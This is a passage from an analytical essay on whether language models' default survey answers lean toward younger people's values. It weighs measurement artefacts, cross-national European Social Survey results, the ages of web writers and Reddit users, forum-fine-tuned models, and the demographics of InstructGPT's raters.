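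Their results also partly support the use of surveys. Different wordings moved both models by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's map, but both stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) adds support by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way politically on a range of questionnaires. A broad lean can thus persist through changes that make single answers unreliable. The age lean, though, is only a few hundredths on the alignment score, so it has less room for error than a whole quarter of a political map.

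### Errors that favour different groups on different topics

A further objection is that models misrepresent different groups each time. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with responses from three waves of the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents into several hundred groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and used an identity prompt to have each model answer as a member of each group.

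Boelaert and colleagues report that the models had a strong bias and little variation on each topic, and that the bias varied at random between topics. They call this pattern "machine bias". A model would give much the same answer whichever identity it was given, so it seemed to represent the groups that held a similar view, and those groups differed by topic. On happiness, Mixtral-8x7B produced less than a third of the variation between groups that the survey found.

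The pattern persists in newer models. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and extended the test to models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the typical match with each group's answers was 0.83 on a scale equivalent to the alignment score. But a crude baseline that gave every group the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of them. The paper also tested whether the groups that differed most in the survey differed most in the models' answers. The median correlation was only 0.06, where 1 would mean the same pattern of differences and 0 no relation.

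These studies test how well models imitate groups, while the claim that models lean young is about their default answers. They are still a reason for caution about results that depend on a few topics. If a model's errors lean young on religion and old on trust, its overall lean will depend on how many survey questions cover each topic.

The objection also seems to conflict with the one based on entropy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that different models ranked groups in much the same order, while Boelaert and colleagues found that the favoured groups changed with the model and the topic. Both can be right because the models in the two studies answered differently. Models that spread their answers almost evenly across the options all give nearly the same results, so they all appear to favour the same groups. Models that give definite answers can match a different group on each topic.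 In both cases, how well a model matches a group depends on how close the group's answers happen to be to those the model would have given anyway.

### How much of the evidence the critique reaches

The entropy explanation fits base models best. Before the adjustment, the exceptions on Pew's questions were Llama 2 70B Chat and two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, for which the match with a group was unrelated to how evenly that group's answers were spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still conclude that entropy accounts for the pattern across all the models and surveys they studied, and they suggest that changes in alignment after fine-tuning could come from order and letter preferences. But the three exceptions were also the models trained with the most computing power, and developers have kept increasing it. The explanation depends on models giving nearly even answers, so it is less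 likely to apply to recent commercial models, several of which give the same reply to most questions every time.

Wightman and colleagues, who tested ten such models in Europe, looked for a similar artefact. They measured how far each respondent's answers were from the scale's midpoint, since people with moderate answers will appear closer to any model that hedges. They also calculated how a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint would score with each group, a baseline that Liu and colleagues lacked. The extremeness of people's answers did not explain the main results, though it may have contributed for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to answer near the midpoint. Those two models also had the highest overall scores of the ten, 0.745 and 0.708. A high score is therefore ambiguous, because a model can get one by hedging as well as by expressing views similar to people's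 own.

Wightman and colleagues also tested how stable the European study's results were by repeatedly resampling each model's 20 replies and recalculating. DeepSeek V4's overall score could fall between 0.594 and 0.650, but the differences between social groups, averaged over the ten models, stayed stable. They concluded that the scores themselves mean little and that the gaps between groups are more dependable. However, the test covers only chance variation in replies to one prompt. They did not reword the questions, so the problem Röttger and colleagues identified remains.

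The measurement explanation most weakens the finding that base models match people over 65 poorly. Base models give nearly even answers, and the finding relies on the Pew questions for which the over-65s are furthest from an even spread. The explanation also weakens the evidence from the reward models that Elle tested. If those models scored the options fairly evenly, they would rank the age groups in the same order for that reason, even if they had learned nothing in common about age.

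This problem only partly affects the results of Liu and colleagues. Their perfect slopes don't establish that models resemble young people, and some may reflect a preference for certain positions on the scale. But a model that answered at random would lean young in most categories only if older Americans' answers were further from the midpoint than younger Americans' in most of them, which no one has shown for this survey. All six models also had steep slopes on the ethical questions, where people's views change with age in ways that have little to do with questionnaire layout.

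The entropy explanation doesn't apply to the comparison by Santy and colleagues, because they used correlations. A model that answered at random would have a correlation near zero with every age group, but GPT-4's was at least 0.56 with each, so its judgements must have depended on the actions it was judging. The study's weakness is still its tiny samples of older people.

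## The case that education, religion and country matter more than age

The early studies compared scores across age groups, which doesn't show that age causes the gaps. Older and younger people also differ in schooling, religion, income and marital status, and any of these could affect how well a model matches them. Wightman and colleagues compared models with a single set of respondents, grouped by 15 social traits and by country of residence. They found the widest gaps between countries and between religious denominations, consistent gaps by education and income, and no pattern by generation that all their models shared.

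### Gaps between countries and social groups

The study covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek V4 and V3, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, counted as two models. The researchers asked every question in English and did not ask the models to adopt an identity, so the results describe default answers. Apart from the Schwartz portraits, the 47 questions cover trust, climate change, European unification, income inequality, gender equality and gay rights.

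Each of the 50,116 respondents has an alignment score with each model, which is their average match with it over all the questions. If a model's most common answer to a five-option question about obedience is 4 and a respondent's answer is 2, they are two steps apart, so their match on that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. For each group, the researchers subtracted each model's average score with everyone from its average score with the group, then took the mean over the ten models. A result of +0.01 means that the group matches the models slightly better than respondents in general do.

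| Trait | Best match | Worst match | Gap in score | Gap in answer steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.54 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 | 0.23 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 | 0.06 |

The last column converts each gap to steps on a six-option scale, like the one the Schwartz portraits use. On that scale, Bulgarians' answers would on average be about half a step further from the models' answers than Swedes' answers are. The gap between men and women would be about a twentieth of a step, with Claude Opus 4.7's answers slightly closer to men's.

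People with more education match the models better, with a noticeable jump between master's and doctoral degrees. Scores also rise with income and are higher for people in white-collar jobs and for those whose families had no money troubles in their childhood. Unemployed people tend to score lower. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar tilt toward educated and wealthy Americans in OpenAI's fine-tuned models, though not in its base models. Immigration background makes little difference (0.0068). Place of residence shows no clear overall pattern, although people on farms or in the countryside score 0.0145 above average.

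Religious people match the models worse than non-religious people do, and politically interested people match them better. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and gay rights contribute to the religious gap. Most models either refuse these questions or answer in favour of equal rights, so people with traditional views match them less well. By the same reasoning, the models should match young people better wherever older people hold more traditional views on these subjects, as older Americans do on homosexuality, but the average over the ten models shows no lean toward the young.

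### Generations without a common pattern

On average, the models match the youngest and oldest generations worst and the generations in between best. Wightman and colleagues don't report the size of this gap, but it must be smaller than the 0.051 spread for religious denomination, the widest of the 15 social traits. They also warn that the average combines models with different patterns.

| Difference from the model's overall score | Youngest | Younger middle | Older middle | Oldest |
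|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that leans young | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Model that leans old | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Average of the two | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Neither model matches both the youngest and the oldest badly, but their average does. Each model has a gap of 0.06 between the generations it matches best and worst, while the average has a gap of only 0.02. Averaging shrinks the generational gaps because they differ between models, and largely preserves the education and income gaps because those are mostly similar. The finding that education matters more than age is therefore well supported for the ten models together, but may not hold for each one. Wightman and colleagues conclude that how well a young or old person matches depends mainly on which model they use.

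The study charts each model's scores by generation, but its text doesn't name the models that lean each way or give the size of their leans. In its comparison of the models' answers, the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models answer much like one another, the three Claude models differ among themselves, and Mistral Large is an outlier. The six similar models also have the lowest overall scores, from 0.581 to 0.611, while the other four score between 0.699 and 0.745. Models that give similar answers must have similar scores with each group of people, so the opposite leans are more likely to separate those six from some of the other four than to divide the six. One style of answering also makes up more than half of the ten-model average.

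All four base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested ranked the age groups in the same order, from youngest to oldest. The order varies among recent commercial models, so it isn't a general property of language models. What caused the change is unclear, because the two studies differ in how old the models are, how they were trained, which countries the respondents came from and which questions were used.

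Results for time spent online also don't fit a simple lean toward the young. The heaviest and the lightest internet users both match the models better than average. If models had picked up the values of the people who write most of the internet, the match should improve steadily with time online. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the training text, but they don't explain the result for light users. That result is puzzling if light users are mostly old, because the oldest generation matches worse than average. Missing answers may be part of the reason, since the survey has no figure for time online for 22.5% of respondents. If many of them rarely use the internet, the "lightest users" in the results are people who go online briefly, and the least connected people are absent.

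### How education can produce an age gap

An age gap can arise even if age itself does not affect how well a person matches a model. For example, if graduates of any age score 0.65 and everyone else scores 0.60, young people will score higher on average if 45% of them have a degree and only 25% of old people do.

| | Graduates' score | Others' score | Share with a degree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
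| Young people | 0.65 | 0.60 | 45% | 0.6225 |
| Old people, if age makes no difference | 0.65 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.6125 |
| Old people, if they score 0.01 higher at each level of education | 0.66 | 0.61 | 25% | 0.6225 |

If age makes no difference, the young still score 0.010 higher, simply because more of them are graduates. This is called a composition effect, and its size is easy to calculate:

composition effect = difference in the share of graduates × difference in score = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010

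The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where the two age groups have equal averages even though an old person matches the model better than a young person with the same education. So the absence of an age gap doesn't prove that age has no effect.

The formula also shows that composition effects are usually small. In the European study, the people who feel most and least comfortable about their household income differ by 0.0385. If one generation had 20 percentage points more people in the most comfortable group than another, and 20 points fewer in the least comfortable group, it would gain less than 0.008.

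For this reason, differences in the makeup of age groups probably can't account on their own for the young lean in the early base models. Davinci's age gap was 0.025, while the gap between its best and worst scores among ideological groups was 0.024. Even if every young person belonged to the best-matched ideological group and every old person to the worst, ideology wouldn't quite produce the age gap. The spread among religious groups was 0.040, so the religious makeup of young and old would have to differ by more than 60 percentage points to produce it. These estimates are rough, because davinci's scores compare whole distributions of answers and don't average as neatly as individual scores do. Several traits together could also explain more than any one of them.

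Education is a more promising explanation for the average pattern in Europe. The European Social Survey interviews people from the age of 15, so many in the youngest generation haven't had time to earn a degree, and many in the oldest grew up when far fewer people went to university. If the generations in between have the most graduates, and models match graduates better, then the youngest and oldest will match worst even if age itself has no effect. But education would then have the same effect on every model that matches graduates better, so it can't easily explain why the generation patterns differ between models. Something else must be involved, either age itself or a trait that affects the models' scores in different ways.

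A person born in 1940 is less likely to have a degree partly because of when they were born, so comparing people with the same education removes one of the ways generation can affect values. Researchers need that comparison to find out why a model matches older people poorly. But a company that wants to know how well its chatbot matches its older users needs the gap between age groups without adjusting for education, since those users will have the education their generation received.

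### Estimates that hold other traits constant

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of age on a model's match with people while holding education, religion and ideology constant. Wightman and colleagues come closest. They predicted each person's alignment score from 15 social traits together, including generation, education, religion and income. This kind of regression would yield an estimate for each generation, but they published only how well the whole set of traits predicts the scores. Ideology isn't among the 15 traits. The survey asks people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, but the researchers treated this as a value question and dropped it from the main analysis because at least one model would not answer it.

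The published results do show how much country matters. A person's country alone accounts for 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. That is about as much as all 15 social traits combined, or more. Together, country and the social traits account for between 27.8% of the variation (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). More than half of the variation is therefore between people from the same country with the same social traits.

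How much country matters depends on the questions. On the 21 Schwartz portraits alone, country accounts for much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social traits. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions about current issues may reflect a country's political climate and media. The age gap a study finds could also depend on its questions, since two people who agree about the importance of tradition may disagree about European unification.

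The researchers also tried a prediction method that allows the effect of one trait to depend on another. It was hardly more accurate than adding up the separate effects, except for Mistral Large. This suggests that the social traits have much the same effects across Europe and that few combinations of traits have unusual effects. An estimated effect of age would therefore probably mean about the same thing for a graduate in Spain as for a non-graduate in Poland.

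Countries, like generations, differ in their mix of people, and for countries Wightman and colleagues did test whether that mix explains the differences in their averages. They gave extra weight to respondents whose traits were unusual for their own country but common in the survey as a whole, until each country had roughly the same social make-up. If composition explained the differences, the country averages should have moved much closer together, but their standard deviation fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The weighting left some differences in make-up, especially in religion, so composition may matter slightly more than these figures imply.

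The same method could give every generation the same mix of education, religion and income. For countries, a composition effect that looked plausible explained very little, so the answer for generations shouldn't be assumed.

Few researchers have looked at people's social traits in this much detail. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, and 29% of the papers reached positive conclusions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) caution that many such conclusions rest on a narrow range of groups. Work on improving models can also leave age out. *ACE-Align* (2026) proposes a way to train models on how four traits (gender, education, residence and marital status) shift people's values in 14 countries.

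### Results by age when models play a part

Some recent studies report results by age for prompts that assign a model an identity, rather than for its default answers, so they show whether it imitates some ages better than others. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (Geng, He and Trotta, 2024) reported major age, gender and cultural biases when it compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey. The study used only nine questions and four countries, and the simulated answers varied far less than people's.

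Da Silva and colleagues report more detailed results. Within each age band, they repeated their two tests on many small groups of people. Accuracy is how well the model matches each group, and structure is whether the groups that differ most among people also differ most in the model's answers. A third measure, adaptability, is whether the model's answers differ between the small groups by as much as people's answers do. The fidelity score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a very low value on any one of them lowers the whole score.

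| Age band | Accuracy | Structure | Fidelity score | Average number of small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.777 | 0.079 | 0.217 | 77 |
| 25–34 | 0.762 | 0.072 | 0.207 | 157 |
| 35–44 | 0.762 | 0.101 | 0.235 | 111 |
| 45–54 | 0.763 | 0.111 | 0.264 | 114 |
| 55–64 | 0.761 | 0.093 | 0.263 | 97 |
| 65–74 | 0.780 | 0.117 | 0.310 | 87 |
| 75 and over | 0.786 | 0.145 | 0.317 | 28 |

Fidelity generally rises with age, which seems to be the opposite of a lean toward the young. But most of the rise reflects structure, which concerns how well a model distinguishes older people from one another. A model could do this fairly well and still give answers that are far from most older people's. Accuracy is closer to what the earlier studies measured, and it differs by only 0.025 between the best and worst age bands. It is highest for the oldest and fairly high for the youngest, whereas Wightman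 and colleagues found the worst average match at both ends of the age range.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. They cover only the four topics Boelaert and colleagues chose. Of the 148 sets of results behind each average, 96 come from models the researchers had fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. The 75-and-over band also contains few small groups, so its structure score is less reliable.

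da Silva and colleagues also calculated how far apart the best and worst fidelity scores are for each trait. Age has the largest average range, 0.287, and employment is close behind at 0.270. The range is about 0.25 for country and 0.24 for marital status, but only 0.18 for education, 0.11 for survey wave and 0.05 for sex. This looks like evidence that age matters more than education or country, but the ranking closely follows the number of categories. There are seven age bands, five categories each for employment, country and marital status, three each for education and survey wave, and two for sex. The highest and lowest of seven numbers tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of three, even if all the numbers are random. For random draws from the same bell curve, the range of seven is on average about 1.6 times the range of three. The range for age is also 1.6 times the range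 for education, so the comparison gives no reason to think that age matters more.

The machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues found may explain why a person's age makes little difference in itself. Da Silva and colleagues report that, in some of the original results, the distance between a small group's real answers and the model's average answer accounted for 93% to 95% of the variation in the model's errors. This distance contributed more than the demographic traits did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

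In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) found that telling a model someone's country improves its answers more than telling it their age. Wang gave two small open models descriptions of 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and had the models answer 42 questions as those people. When the descriptions contained only gender, age and birth year, the models' country averages were almost unrelated to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education and income, brought no consistent improvement.

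That comparison favours country because it tests whether the models rank countries correctly. Countries probably differ too little in age structure for people's ages to reveal which country is more trusting or more religious. A fairer test for age is whether a model can tell apart people in the same country. Wang found that the models could barely do this with any version of the prompt, even with the fullest descriptions, so they made almost no use of age, education or the other details. *SocioBench* (2025), which draws on more than 480,000 survey records from over 30 countries, also found that models do poorly with individuals, with only 30% to 40% accuracy.

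## Whether the training text was written by younger people

A common explanation for why early models lean young is that young people wrote the models' training text. Santurkar and colleagues suggest something close to this to explain why the four base models have strikingly similar scores across demographic groups. All four learned from snapshots of the internet, so they may imitate "similar pools of human writers".

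Authorship of the training text can explain an age skew only if younger people write more of the web than older people do, their writing makes up much of the text that companies train on, and each writer influences a model's values roughly in proportion to how much they wrote.

### How old the web's writers are

People who make this claim often rely on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of large language models. The paper argues that internet text overrepresents younger people and people in developed countries because internet access is uneven. Its only figure on age comes from the discussion site Reddit, where 64% of American users were between 18 and 29. Its figure for Wikipedia is on gender, with women and girls making up only 8.8% to 15% of editors.

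The 64% comes from a Pew report, *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, by Barthel, Stocking and colleagues (2016). Only 4% of US adults used Reddit at the time, so a survey of 5,000 adults would include about 200 Reddit users, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The weighting may also have affected the figure. Fortune (2016) put the share under 30 at 56% when the report first came out, and Pew reissued the report three months later with new weights. The 64% is therefore imprecise, but both figures are far above the 22% of US adults who were under 30, so Reddit's users were clearly young.

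The figure of 64% for the share of Reddit's users who are under 30 is also out of date. Gottfried and Park (2025) report in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, a survey of 5,022 people, that 26% of US adults now use Reddit. Adults under 30 are still far more likely to use it than older adults, but they make up only about a fifth of the adult population. They could still be 64% of Reddit's users only if about 83% of them used the site. That would be more than the 80% of them who use Instagram, even though Instagram has nearly twice as many adult users overall.

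Gottfried and Park also give the percentage of each age group that uses four other platforms every day. The last two columns of the table are estimates of the age makeup of those daily users, assuming that people under 30 and people over 65 are each a fifth of US adults.

| Daily users | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Under-30s among daily users | Over-65s among daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
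| Facebook | 49% | 58% | 54% | 45% | 19% | 17% |
| YouTube | 66% | 54% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 11% |
| TikTok | 47% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 39% | 4% |
| X (Twitter) | 18% | 10% | 9% | 4% | 36% | 8% |

Adults under 30 are a minority of daily users on all four platforms. On the three with a clear age gap, people between 30 and 64 make up more than half. People over 65 are underrepresented at least as much as people in their twenties are overrepresented. The base models' scores show a similar pattern, dropping most between people aged 50 to 64 and those 65 and over. But two of these platforms are mainly for video, and none of the figures show who writes.

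Many people who use a website write little or nothing on it. In 2016, Barthel and colleagues found that a minority of Reddit users were responsible for the heavy commenting. The share of text that comes from young people depends both on how many of them there are and on how much each writes:

young share of text = (young users × words each) ÷ (young users × words each + older users × words each)

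Surveys of who uses a site can't be used to work out how much of its text young people wrote, because they don't measure how much each user writes. If 64% of users are young and older users write twice as much each, the young share of the text is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 2 × 0.36), or 47%. If young users write twice as much instead, their share is 78%.

Younger Americans are overrepresented among the users of several large platforms, and people over 65 are underrepresented. Young adults therefore probably write more than their share of the web's casual conversation, though not necessarily most of it. We can infer little from this about who writes the rest of the web.

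### From Reddit's users to a model's training text

Another problem with the 64% figure is that it describes the Reddit users who chose the training text, who were mostly not the people who wrote it. Bender and colleagues cite the figure because OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 22-year-old could therefore add a 55-year-old's newspaper article to the training set by posting a link to it.

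Barthel and colleagues found that 62% of the Reddit posts they studied linked to another website, although a quarter of those links went to common image or video hosts.

The difference between text that Reddit users wrote and pages they linked to can get lost in retelling. *Stochastic Parrots*, a magazine article in Science for the People, calls Reddit itself an important source of training data and adds that 64% of its users are under thirty. A reader would reasonably conclude that people in their teens and twenties wrote that part of the text. Some developers do train on Reddit comments, and the users' ages are more relevant to their models. For GPT-2, the users' ages matter only through their effect on which links the users favored.

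That taste also influenced GPT-3, whose original version, davinci, is one of the base models that lean young. As Bender and colleagues describe it, OpenAI started with Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages gathered over eight years. It then trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents into types, to pick out the pages most similar to a set of preferred examples, which were Wikipedia, a collection of books and the pages linked from Reddit. A page that no Reddit user had seen could therefore enter the training data because it resembled pages that Reddit users liked.

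It is unclear which age group this filter favoured. Young people's interests may have influenced which subjects it selected. But because it was built to find text resembling encyclopedia articles and books, it may also have favoured edited prose and discarded informal posts, many of them by young people. Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what the filter removed besides the gibberish it was meant to catch.

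"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes one way that training data could miss older people's writing. Some older adults in the United States and Britain blog about age discrimination, and some prefer blogs to popular social media sites for discussing sensitive topics. Web crawlers find pages by following links, so they are less likely to reach a small community of blogs that few other sites link to. This is plausible, and it would apply even if older people wrote a great deal, but the paper does not count how many such blogs the crawlers missed.

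Other filters could have the opposite effect. The developers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, another large set of web text, discarded every page containing any of about 400 words they considered obscene, most related to sex. Bender and colleagues object that this removes text written by and for LGBTQ people. If younger people swear more in public posts or write more openly about sex, the filter would also make the remaining authors older on average.

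People who write for a living probably wrote much of the text that remains after these steps. GPT-3's training text came mostly from Common Crawl, which includes news sites, company pages and reference works as well as personal pages and forums. Bender and colleagues also cite an investigation that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites alone in GPT-2's training data. Web pages seldom give their authors' ages, but people who write books and newspaper articles are adults with careers, many of them well past 30. Some books in a training set may be by people who died long ago.

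The idea that young people's writing dominates the training text is therefore the least supported part of the explanation. To test it, researchers would need to know how much of a model's training data each kind of text makes up, and the ages of a sample of the people who wrote it. The statistics on Reddit's users don't include either.

### Whether models take on their authors' values

Even a corpus written mostly by young people might not give a model their values, because much text, such as encyclopedia entries and product descriptions, usually doesn't express the writer's views on subjects like divorce. The European results also don't suggest that agreement with the models rises in proportion to time spent online, since light internet users also matched them better than average.

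The cleanest test would be to train several models from scratch on text that differed only in its authors' ages, then give each model the same survey. No such experiment appears to have been published. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) did something similar by fine-tuning. They used Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only members of a particular group are supposed to answer. They made 11 versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using 13 of these forums. They trained each version on one group's answers using an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model.

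Three of the versions represent age groups. Haller and colleagues trained the teenage version on 20,000 questions and answers, half from a forum for girls and half from one for boys. They used another 20,000 for the version representing people over 30 and 15,500 for the one representing "old people". They chose the answers with the most votes from readers and left out anything longer than 75 words.

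Haller and colleagues looked mainly at sample replies. The teenage and "old people" versions both answered no on whether socialism is a viable system, yes on whether immigration policies should be stricter, and no on whether gun laws should be stricter. The over-30 version answered yes to all three. These short labels are not reliable, however. In the full replies on gun laws, the "old people" version began with "Yes" and the teenage version supported tighter background checks and limits on which guns people can buy, although both were labelled "no".

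They also had each version complete a standard set of sentence openings and used a program to classify the tone of the results.

| Share of completions | Teenagers | Over 30 | "Old people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about Christianity | 4.7% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Negative about Christianity | 17.0% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| Negative about capitalism | 31.8% | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Negative about socialism | 16.2% | 23.6% | 20.8% |

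The teenage version was the least positive and the most negative about Christianity, as expected if it had absorbed the views of a less religious generation. But the teenage and "old people" versions were equally negative about capitalism, and the over-30 version was the most negative about socialism. The training text clearly changed the models' output, but the political results don't follow a simple age pattern.

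Haller and colleagues caution that each version represents only the members of a group who post on Reddit. This matters most for older people, because those who answer questions on a forum full of younger users may differ from others their age. The groups also overlap. For example, the version for women answered the question about gun laws as an Australian.

### Comparing the forum-trained models with real people

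In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues compared a later edition of OpinionGPT, built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model, with people's answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They drew 500 replies to each question from each version. They then measured how far each version's answers were from those of the matching group of people, using nearly the same method as the alignment score.

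The study can't compare young adults with old ones. It leaves out the teenage version because the survey data cover only adults. The forum for "old people" is for anyone born in or before 1980, and Williams and colleagues chose the matching survey respondents by the same definition. The interviews took place from 2017 to 2022, so some of these respondents were still in their late thirties. The other age group was people over 30 who were born after 1980, so none was much older than 41.

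Every version, including both age versions, matched its own group better than the original Phi-3 Mini did, as one would expect if models learn values from the people who wrote their training text. The "old people" and Middle Eastern versions were still among those with a poorer match. Williams and colleagues suggest that the Reddit data may represent these groups poorly. The amount of data can't be the whole reason, because the Middle Eastern version was trained on 20,000 examples, nearly twice as many as the German version. It may matter more which older or Middle Eastern people post in English on Reddit.

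A better match doesn't prove that a version learned what its group believes. The fine-tuned versions gave more varied answers than the original model, often more varied than people's own, and variety alone can improve a match. Williams and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.6 to 1.0. OpinionGPT's average match rose from 0.777 to 0.808 on a scale equivalent to the alignment score, although the extra randomness contained no information about anyone's values. That gain of 0.031 was larger than OpinionGPT's lead over identity prompts at the temperature they used for the main results, which was 0.021.

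Williams and colleagues compared each version only with its own group. Comparing it with the other groups too would be one way to separate the two explanations. If the "old people" version matched people in their thirties as well as it matched older people, the improvement would have little to do with age.

Their second test does look at differences between groups. Among people, groups that score high on one question tend to score high or low on certain others. The researchers calculated these relationships for every pair of questions with ordered answers, both across the ten groups of people and across the ten fine-tuned versions. The correlation between the two patterns was only 0.09. It would be about 0 if the relationships were random, and two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.999. Identity prompts did slightly better than fine-tuning, at 0.158.

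This is weak evidence that the versions differ from one another as real groups do. It mixes age with nationality, gender and politics, so it doesn't isolate what the models learned about age. The model is also small, and its answers change easily with the layout of the questions. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer of the "old people" version by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest shift of any group. Williams and colleagues therefore reversed the order for half of the replies, which balances the bias but also makes the answers more spread out.

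The two studies suggest that a model's answers depend on who wrote its training text, at least when developers train it on one group's writing alone. They don't show that the model reproduces the group's values accurately, or what happens when young people write, for example, 40% of a very large and varied corpus, which is the kind of case the explanation for the young lean assumes.

### What the same explanation predicts about education

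If base models answer like the people who write on the web or choose its popular pages, they should match those people's education and politics as well as their age. About 40% of American college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of those with a high school education or less, according to Gottfried and Park. People who write books, newspapers and reference works are probably also better educated than the public.

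But the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested came closest to the people with the least education and the lowest incomes.

| Alignment score with | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| High school graduates | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.816 |
| College graduates | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.797 | 0.802 |
| Postgraduates | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
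| Family income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.797 |

The gap between the least and most educated is wider than the gap between the youngest and oldest in all four models, though only barely for davinci. If the age gap is evidence that young people wrote the training text, the education gap is at least as strong evidence that people who never finished high school wrote it, which is hard to believe.

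The political results are also a problem for the explanation. In 2016, Barthel and colleagues found that 47% of people who got news on Reddit called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of US adults. But all four base models matched moderates best, and three of the four matched conservatives better than liberals. The models did match men better than women, as expected from Reddit's mostly male users, but only by 0.003 to 0.010.

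The base models' even spread of answers explains these results without any assumptions about who wrote the text. Someone could still argue that the relevant authors are young people with little education. Such people certainly use the internet, and Gottfried and Park report that TikTok is most popular with young adults and less popular with college graduates than with everyone else. But TikTok is mainly a video platform, and a filter that looks for pages like those in Wikipedia and books is unlikely to favour its users' writing.

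Recent commercial models fit the prediction about education better, since they match educated people more closely. But they don't share a lean toward the young, and after fine-tuning, their answers could also reflect the views of people who didn't write the original training text.

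## What fine-tuning does to the skew

### Who the raters were

Fine-tuning involves far fewer people than the training text does, and OpenAI has published the ages of some of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

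| Age | Share of raters | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 26.3% | 5 |
| 25–34 | 47.4% | 9 |
| 35–44 | 10.5% | 2 |
| 45–54 | 10.5% | 2 |
| 55–64 | 5.3% | 1 |
| 65 and over | 0% | 0 |

People over 65 are about a fifth of US adults, so only about 1 in 70 random groups of 19 adults would include none of them. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts the number of contractors at 40, so about half of them didn't answer the survey.

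The raters who replied were also mostly not American, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Young people's views may differ between countries, so young raters won't necessarily pull a model toward the answers that young Americans give Pew.

Information about other raters is less complete. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes raters from an earlier OpenAI project as varied in age and more likely to be White and American. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that by January 2024, users in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback on its models, but the number of countries doesn't show how old those users were. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public. The 19 replies may not, therefore, describe the people who rated text-davinci-003,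 the most recent OpenAI model in their study.

OpenAI also chose its InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. The researchers say they could not legally hire by demographic group. Screening for agreement probably weakens the effect of a rater's age, because an older candidate who passes already judges answers much as the researchers do.

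### How ratings change a model

Raters influenced InstructGPT in two ways. They wrote example answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. This stage used about 12,700 prompts, most of them by the raters themselves. Raters also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the researchers used these pairs to train a reward model. It gives every answer a score, r, and the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction is

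probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula fits when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's.

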